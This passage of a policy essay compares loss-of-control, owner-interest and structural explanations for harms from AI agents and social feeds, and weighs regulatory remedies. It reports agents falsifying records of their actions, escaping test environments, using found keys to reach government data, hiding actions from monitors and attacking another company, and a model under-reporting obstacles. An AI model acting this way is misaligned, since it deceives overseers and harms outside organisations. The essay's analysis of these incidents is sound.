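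Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Such tampering is closer to resisting control than anything a feed does. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and METR does not describe them as trying to stop staff from switching them off. But staff need accurate records to supervise agents, so the tampering could do the same damage to oversight whatever the agents' aim.

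METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. More seriously, the review did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of when OpenAI should have stopped them.

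The evidence on that question comes mainly from OpenAI and from lawyers suing it. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they had the software rebuilt and let the tests resume. OpenAI also says that its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

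### Other incidents

*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations by its own models. Anadolu Agency also reported that the company had set up the tests incorrectly and that the breaches went back to April. People made the mistake that gave the models the chance to attack outsiders, but that does not mean anyone wanted the models to do so.

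IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's claim that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes two episodes in the United States. Agents used developer keys they had found to collect data from the Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. Other agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. These two US episodes seem to have done little harm.

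The published totals vary enormously because they count different things. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not necessarily successful attacks. By late October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Most of these are probably minor or still unexplained, and the total is a poor measure of how often agents cause real damage.

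### What the pauses cost

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI said these measures came at significant cost and delayed its research.

On 20 September, after OpenAI tightened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California, the company's monitors detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. OpenAI had announced in August that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It isn't clear whether this alert was among the most severe.

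OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then the company had cut off the models' internet access, and its security tests during the pause had found further ways for agents to escape. Later that month METR and Redwood Research described more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches.

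In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because the update did not reliably stay within its authority or report well enough on its own work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The delay set OpenAI back nearly two months in a close race with Anthropic.

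The money and time spent did not fully fix the problem. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, although the document compares GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6 and doesn't show whether it improved on the shelved version. The loss-of-control account predicts this outcome, in which a company pays for a correction and still has the problem.

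### Responsible, but in control?

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, rejects that account and has dismissed stories of rogue AI as science fiction. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. The state says that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections, and that it used an environment with known kinds of weakness to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has ruled on these claims. They are a legal version of Garzón's argument that whoever deploys a system without controls must answer for it.

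OpenAI's own findings support much of the state's case. In a test it designed afterwards, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July might not have done so, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

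The tests were supposed to measure what the models could do without some protections, which was a reason to remove them. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, which can watch an agent without making it less capable.

All of this is strong evidence that OpenAI was responsible, but not that it wanted the attack, and the state's lawyers don't claim in their complaint that it did. They make OpenAI's "loss of control" part of the accusation. They say that the models "do not behave predictably" and argue that the company knew it could not rely on them and ran the tests anyway.

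OpenAI had good reason to expect that some agent would try to escape, because METR had already documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. There is much less evidence that anyone expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves and attack another company. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that forbidden probing and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during training. It could have found this earlier if it had looked, so it was partly responsible for its own ignorance, as Meta was for its inability to detect scams in 2022.

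OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If so, competition may have pushed all the laboratories to test powerful models before being able to contain them. That would fit both the structural account and Couldry's view that the pursuit of profit loosens control. But the reply does little to excuse OpenAI, because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to anticipate.

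### Are the warnings marketing?

Garzón remarks that AI companies have warned of catastrophe for years while their share prices soared. When he wrote this in September 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares, so the better measure for these two companies is what private investors would pay. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The attack on Hugging Face had not frightened investors away, and it may have persuaded some that the models were powerful. By mid-November, after the second pause and the shelved release, Bloomberg put the valuation in the new funding round at $1.25 trillion. Two figures are not enough to tell whether the safety problems caused the difference.

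The charge is more plausible when applied to forecasts than to incident reports. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Such a prediction is easy to make and gives customers the impression that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. But Amodei made it while arguing for slower development.

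OpenAI's account of July is poor advertising by comparison. In it, the company tells customers that its agents cheated to no purpose, that its leaders did not understand what one of their teams had seen, and that nobody had switched on the monitors. California is now using these admissions against OpenAI. The state also says that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of at least 80 losses of control. If the company had wanted to advertise dangerous agents, it would have had little reason not to report the rest.

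The disclosures were not entirely voluntary, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part. The pauses were costly but short, and a company worth over a trillion dollars can recover the cost of stopping training for 11 days if customers trust it more afterwards. The costs are evidence against the claim that the warnings were only talk, but they don't rule out a commercial motive for publicising them.

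People also sometimes blame uncontrollable AI for ordinary faults. In November, after failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible, though he was almost certain the failures were not cyberattacks. The causes identified so far are a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

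### From agents back to feeds

Of these cases, the GPT-4o update most resembles a feed. OpenAI rewarded approval because approval could be measured, much as platforms reward clicks. A feed doesn't need to act on its own to go wrong in the same way.

OpenAI could correct ChatGPT's flattery more easily than a platform could correct a feed, because it could restore the old model in a day and see at once whether the flattery had stopped. People who leave X's ranked feed still follow the accounts it led them to, and a platform that damages political life may not find out for years. Some ChatGPT users may have acted on bad advice, though, and restoring the old model did not undo that.

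The Hugging Face attack is much weaker evidence about feeds. Those agents could run code and look for ways around their limits, which a ranking model can't do. OpenAI also gained nothing from the attack, while a platform often profits from the posts that cause harm. Runaway agents at another company don't explain why Meta disbanded a team that was reducing fraud.

That could change if platforms let agents run their feeds. An agent told to raise engagement, and allowed to rewrite the ranking code and launch the winners of A/B tests, might raise the measured figure in a way that staff had neither requested nor noticed. Like OpenAI, the company would then need accurate records of what the agent had done.

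## What each account implies for law and regulation

When regulators choose a remedy, they are assuming a cause, even if they don't state it. Meta disbanded a team that was reducing fraud. More testing would not have saved the team, because Meta already knew about the fraud. OpenAI's leaders did not understand what their agents were doing until after the agents had attacked another company. The threat of a larger fine might have made them look harder, but they would not have learned what the agents were doing from the fine itself.

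### Remedies and the causes they suit

If companies cannot predict or correct their systems, they need better information and more time. Regulators can require them to test a new version before release, monitor it afterwards, report incidents and keep a way of switching it off. Governments can also pay for research into methods of control that don't exist yet. Testing helps only if it measures the right thing, and no test of the GPT-4o version that flattered users measured flattery. Feeds are harder to test, because a test on some of a platform's users can't detect damage to a whole election. A regulator could instead make a platform launch a major change in some regions months before others. Shutdown powers also have limits, because users who leave X's ranked feed still follow the accounts it led them to.

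If owners profit from a harm, courts and regulators have to make it cost more than it earns, because better information won't stop them. Meta's staff expected any fines to be smaller than six months' revenue from the riskiest scam advertisements. Suppose a company earns $7 billion a year from a harm and expects a case against it to take three years. To deter the company, a fine has to exceed $21 billion if punishment is certain, and $42 billion if the chance of punishment is one in two. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the European Union could fine Meta at most a little over €12 billion for a serious breach of the EU's platform law, although that fine would cover only the harm in Europe.

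Lawmakers can also remove the source of the profit, for example by banning advertisements that use minors' personal data. Antitrust cases and letting users choose how their feeds are ranked weaken an owner's power over what people see. But in November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, largely because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube. If competition causes the harm, a break-up could make it worse by adding another company competing for the same teenagers' attention. Public ownership would remove the shareholders, but a public platform that ranked posts by clicks would probably produce much of the harm that Lerman describes. Public ownership would also give a government with its own political interests control over a feed.

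On the structural account, a rule has to bind every competitor at once, so that no company loses users by obeying it. If the problem is how posts spread, lawmakers may have to change sharing itself, for example by adopting Haugen's copy-and-paste rule for heavily reshared posts. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxing activities that are useful in moderation but harmful in excess, and giving the revenue to the people harmed. On that principle, a government could tax every platform for each hour a minor spends on it beyond two hours a day.

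Korinek and Balwit also distinguish between rules for the company and rules for the system. A company can hide its reasons for a decision, but an outsider can test whether its loan-approval algorithm treats two groups alike. A rule requiring equal treatment restrains a lender that wants to discriminate and helps one that discriminates by accident. Regulators can use such a rule before they know whether the company is unwilling or unable to behave better.

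### Korinek's AI Control Council

In his 2021 Brookings essay, Korinek proposed a federal agency, the AI Control Council, with separate powers for direct control and social control. He and Balwit later called these two problems direct alignment and social alignment.

For direct control, the Council would fund and steer research. Korinek argues that private companies have too little reason to do this work for the public's benefit, even though they own the most powerful computers and employ most of the researchers. For social control, the Council would decide which systems to oversee, using criteria such as the computing power they need and the number of people they reach. It could order a company to assess a system's effects, choose the measures that the company reports, and run its own audits and experiments. If it found a risk, it could order a remedy and check that the company complied.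 It would also publish what it learned, so that customers, workers and investors could avoid the worst companies.

The Council would only advise where an agency already exists, so the highway safety regulator would still handle crashes involving self-driving cars. It would act directly on harms that no agency covers, and Korinek gives the example of how social networks' recommendations affect mental health. He admits that the Council would struggle to recruit experts, who are scarce, and that it could hold back useful technology. But he also makes the structural argument that common rules might help the industry by preventing a race to the bottom.

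The Council would not need to know the cause of a harm in advance, because the power to run experiments would let it carry out the correction test itself. It could make a platform try a change, then measure both the harm and the lost revenue. But it might mistake a company that is unwilling to fix a harm for one that is unable to. In 2022 Meta could not detect scams well, partly because it had not paid for the work. Unless the Council's inspectors examined budgets as well as code, they might see only the technical failure, and the Council might spend public money on research that Meta could afford and had declined to fund.

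Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* proposes an agency that works more closely with industry. The agency would identify a risk, bring in company experts to help write a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough and punish those who broke it. This approach suits a technical problem that the companies understand best, but it is a poor way to deal with owners who profit from the harm, because they would help write the rules.

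### The Digital Services Act

The European Union already has some of the powers that Korinek wanted. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. This requirement mainly addresses loss of control, since it makes companies find out what their systems do. Large platforms must also offer a version of their feed that does not depend on profiling, which gives users a way to avoid the owner's ranking. But most people in Gauthier and colleagues' study had kept X's default ranked feed, so an opt-in alternative may protect few users. The DSA also gives approved researchers access to platforms' data, which they could use to find out which account is right.

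On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said the risk appeared in Meta's first four annual assessments and stayed largely unchanged. Because Meta has already reported the risk four times, a fifth report is unnecessary. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities, make it easier to report scams in bulk and share warnings with banks. Meta can still contest the finding.

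The Commission has gone further with TikTok by criticising the ranking itself. In November it preliminarily found that the "For You" feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. Lerman similarly complains that systems learn from what people do rather than what they want. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos and test the algorithm regularly.

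TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The proposed remedy also has risks. YouTube adopted viewing time to get rid of clickbait. TikTok's users react to so few videos that the company would know much less about what they like without viewing time. A feed based on stated preferences could also stay one-sided, as it did in Milli and colleagues' simulation. If the Commission orders the change, it should require TikTok to introduce it in some countries first and publish the results.

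This is the third preliminary finding against TikTok in 2026. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists one on addictive design in February and another on the protection of minors in July. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook are too addictive and do too little to keep out children under 13, which Meta disputes.

In other cases the company was clearly able to comply. Late in 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA, partly because its blue check marks misled users. X proposed corrections, which the Commission accepted in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026) reports that X still wants a court to annul the fine and that the US Justice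 Department has applied to support X's case. Meta needed no new research to shorten its form for reporting illegal content. In November it agreed to let users complete a report in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

By December the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the DSA but had fined only X and two Chinese shopping sites, Temu and AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services more than it wants fines. Patience makes sense if a company is trying to fix a difficult problem, but a company that profits from the harm keeps earning money from it while the Commission waits.

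### Europe's bans

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act, a separate law, has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company can't escape it just by saying it meant no harm. But a prosecutor would have to show that the technique was manipulative and that it significantly impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. That would be difficult to show without the company's records for a feed that learned to shift its users' tastes, as some simulated recommenders did.

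A ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced its existing ones, since X users had Grok make at least 23,000 sexualised images of children while the DSA was already in force. When a tool's abuse is easy to predict, a ban has the advantage that regulators need not wait for the company to assess the risk.

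### Feeds and the American courts

New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (2024) forbid platforms to give minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent. From January 2027, the California act also requires companies to determine whether a user is a minor. Both acts suit the structural account because they apply to competing platforms alike. Neither requires proof that a company knew about a harm.

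The Constitution limits such laws because it protects speech, which can include how a platform presents posts. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of California's act in place but blocked a section that would have required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Less than a year later, Meta agreed to hide them in its settlement with the states. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers objected to such concessions, which they thought courts would have struck down if a law had required them.

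Section 230, a 1996 federal law, stops people from suing a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Plaintiffs in the addiction cases have therefore sued over product design, such as endless scrolling, and over missing warnings. In many states, someone who claims that a design is defective must show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed, so juries apply a version of the correction test. A company that could not correct its system might win on that point. It could still lose for failing to warn people, as Meta and YouTube did in Los Angeles.

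Ranking is harder to classify because it is both part of a platform's design and a selection of other people's posts. In 2024 one appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. In 2025 another upheld the dismissal of a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise a mass murderer. Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the question, a company's liability for the same kind of ranking may depend on where the victim sues.

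In 2024 Congress applied the owner-interest account to TikTok, though it was worried about a foreign government rather than profit. It required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see it banned, and it barred the new company from cooperating with ByteDance to operate the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the danger to Americans' data, without relying on the fear that China might manipulate the feed. The law does not limit how the owner ranks videos, so a new owner could still rank them by viewing time to sell advertising.

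### Paying to bind competitors

Meta's settlement with the states is an unusual attempt to regulate an industry through one company. Meta will pay at least $12 billion, and another $5 billion if its main rivals accept similar terms. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and found no precedent for it. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which will receive $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok.

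The reach of a daily time limit depends heavily on whether it also covers Meta's rivals. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* describes a study that used phone records from 1,803 young people. A two-hour limit on Meta's apps alone would have affected 7.7% of them, compared with 63.1% for a limit across five platforms. The larger figure probably counts time on all five together. If so, it overstates what the settlement can achieve, because each company would time only its own apps and a teenager who reached one limit could switch to another company's app. A block on Meta's apps between midnight and 6am would have affected 77.8% of the teenagers who used them, and extending it to all five platforms would have raised the figure only to 88.3%. The study does not show how many teenagers would sleep longer or feel better. Its lead author and a co-author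 have been expert witnesses in social media lawsuits.

Keller raises a serious concern about officials who earn money by getting a company's rivals to settle. A state that stands to gain millions may not check whether the terms are good, and the company that wrote them can choose limits that hurt its rivals more than itself. A statute could bind the same companies without the payments, but it would have to survive a court challenge.

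### The White House accord and calls to slow down

The proposals that followed the summer's AI incidents combine the loss-of-control and structural accounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The rest depends on competitors, and companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop rivals from jointly restricting supply. A government would probably have to approve the agreement or impose it.

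On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for breaking it. Such an accord may help companies that want to control their systems but don't know how. It will do much less if a company profits from a harm or fears that another signatory will break the accord.

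### If the regulator has the wrong cause

Compulsive use by teenagers shows how each remedy can fail. The table assumes in each column that only one cause is at work.

| Remedy | If companies have lost control | If the harm serves their owners | If the cause is structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Staff find the features that keep teenagers scrolling and can change them | The companies already know, so little changes | Each company learns of the harm but won't act alone |
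| Heavy fines for one company | It pays but doesn't know what to fix, and may remove harmless features | It changes the feed if the fine exceeds the profit | Teenagers move to its rivals |
| A new owner | The new owner inherits a system that nobody understands | The feed improves if the new owner wants something other than viewing time | The new owner faces the same competition and the same users |
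| The same limits on use for all platforms | Teenagers are exposed for less time, even if nobody knows which feature does the damage | Profitable late-night use falls, but the companies look for loopholes | No company loses teenagers to a rival that ignores the limits |

Regulators who act on the wrong account can delay a fix as well as waste money. If they order tests from a company that already knows about the harm, it can say for years that it is cooperating. If they fine a company that can't find the cause, it may stop studying the problem, because its own research could become evidence against it.

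Common limits are rarely the best remedy for any one cause, but they do some good whichever of the three is at work. An expected-loss calculation shows when that is enough. Suppose the harm is 100 if nobody acts, and the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that owners' interests are the cause, a 30% chance that the cause is structural and a 20% chance that companies have lost control. The invented figures below give the harm that would remain, including any harm the remedy causes.

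| Remedy | Lost control (20%) | Owner interest (50%) | Structural (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | 30 | 90 | 85 | 76.5 |
| Heavy fines for one company | 85 | 20 | 75 | 49.5 |
| Common limits | 50 | 45 | 45 | 46.0 |

Fines are by far the best remedy if owners' interests cause the harm, which is the most likely case, but common limits have the lower expected loss. Common limits are 25 points worse than fines in that case, and on average 32 points better if the cause is one of the other two. With these numbers, and if the relative likelihood of the other two causes stays the same, the regulator should choose common limits unless the chance that owners' interests are the cause is above 32/(25 + 32), or about 56%.

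If internal documents raised that chance to 70%, the expected loss would be 37.7 from fines and 45.6 from common limits, so the regulator should switch to fines. Fines would be the better choice even at 50% if companies found loopholes in the limits and the harm under the owner-interest account rose from 45 to 55. The same calculation works if several causes are active at once and the percentages are their shares of the harm, provided each remedy acts on each share separately. A regulator can also combine remedies, and common limits need fines to enforce them anyway.

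### The political uses of each account

Critics on the left object that talk of lost control excuses the people in charge, as talk of runaway technology once helped Speer. Such talk may also favour large companies. A $10 million outside audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year. *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so the same audit would take about 0.005% of it. OpenAI could likewise bear the costs of the mandatory national safety rules it called for in September 2026 more easily than a new competitor could.

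Lawmakers can accept that a company doesn't fully control its system and still hold the company responsible. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if it took reasonable care, so it can't escape liability by arguing that it didn't expect the system's behaviour. California likewise treats OpenAI's loss of control as part of the accusation rather than as a defence. Lawmakers can protect small companies by reserving the most expensive duties for large ones, as the DSA does. That is harder with AI agents, since a small company's agents could also break into other people's computers.

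The opposite objection is that people who see only greed will neglect technical failures. If they treat every harm as a choice, they will see no reason to fund software that can recognise misleading comments about vaccines in dozens of languages, which even a well-intentioned reformer who took over a platform would need. Blame can also make technical problems harder to discover, because it punishes companies for doing research like Facebook's on teenage girls.

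Regulators can reduce that problem by making the research compulsory. If every large platform has to measure the same harms and give the results to an auditor, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant. Regulators can also be more lenient when a company promptly reports an accident than when it conceals one. American pilots who report their own unintentional violations can often avoid a penalty, which gives investigators information they would otherwise never see. Platforms should not get the same leniency for a harm that they report every year but do not try to fix.
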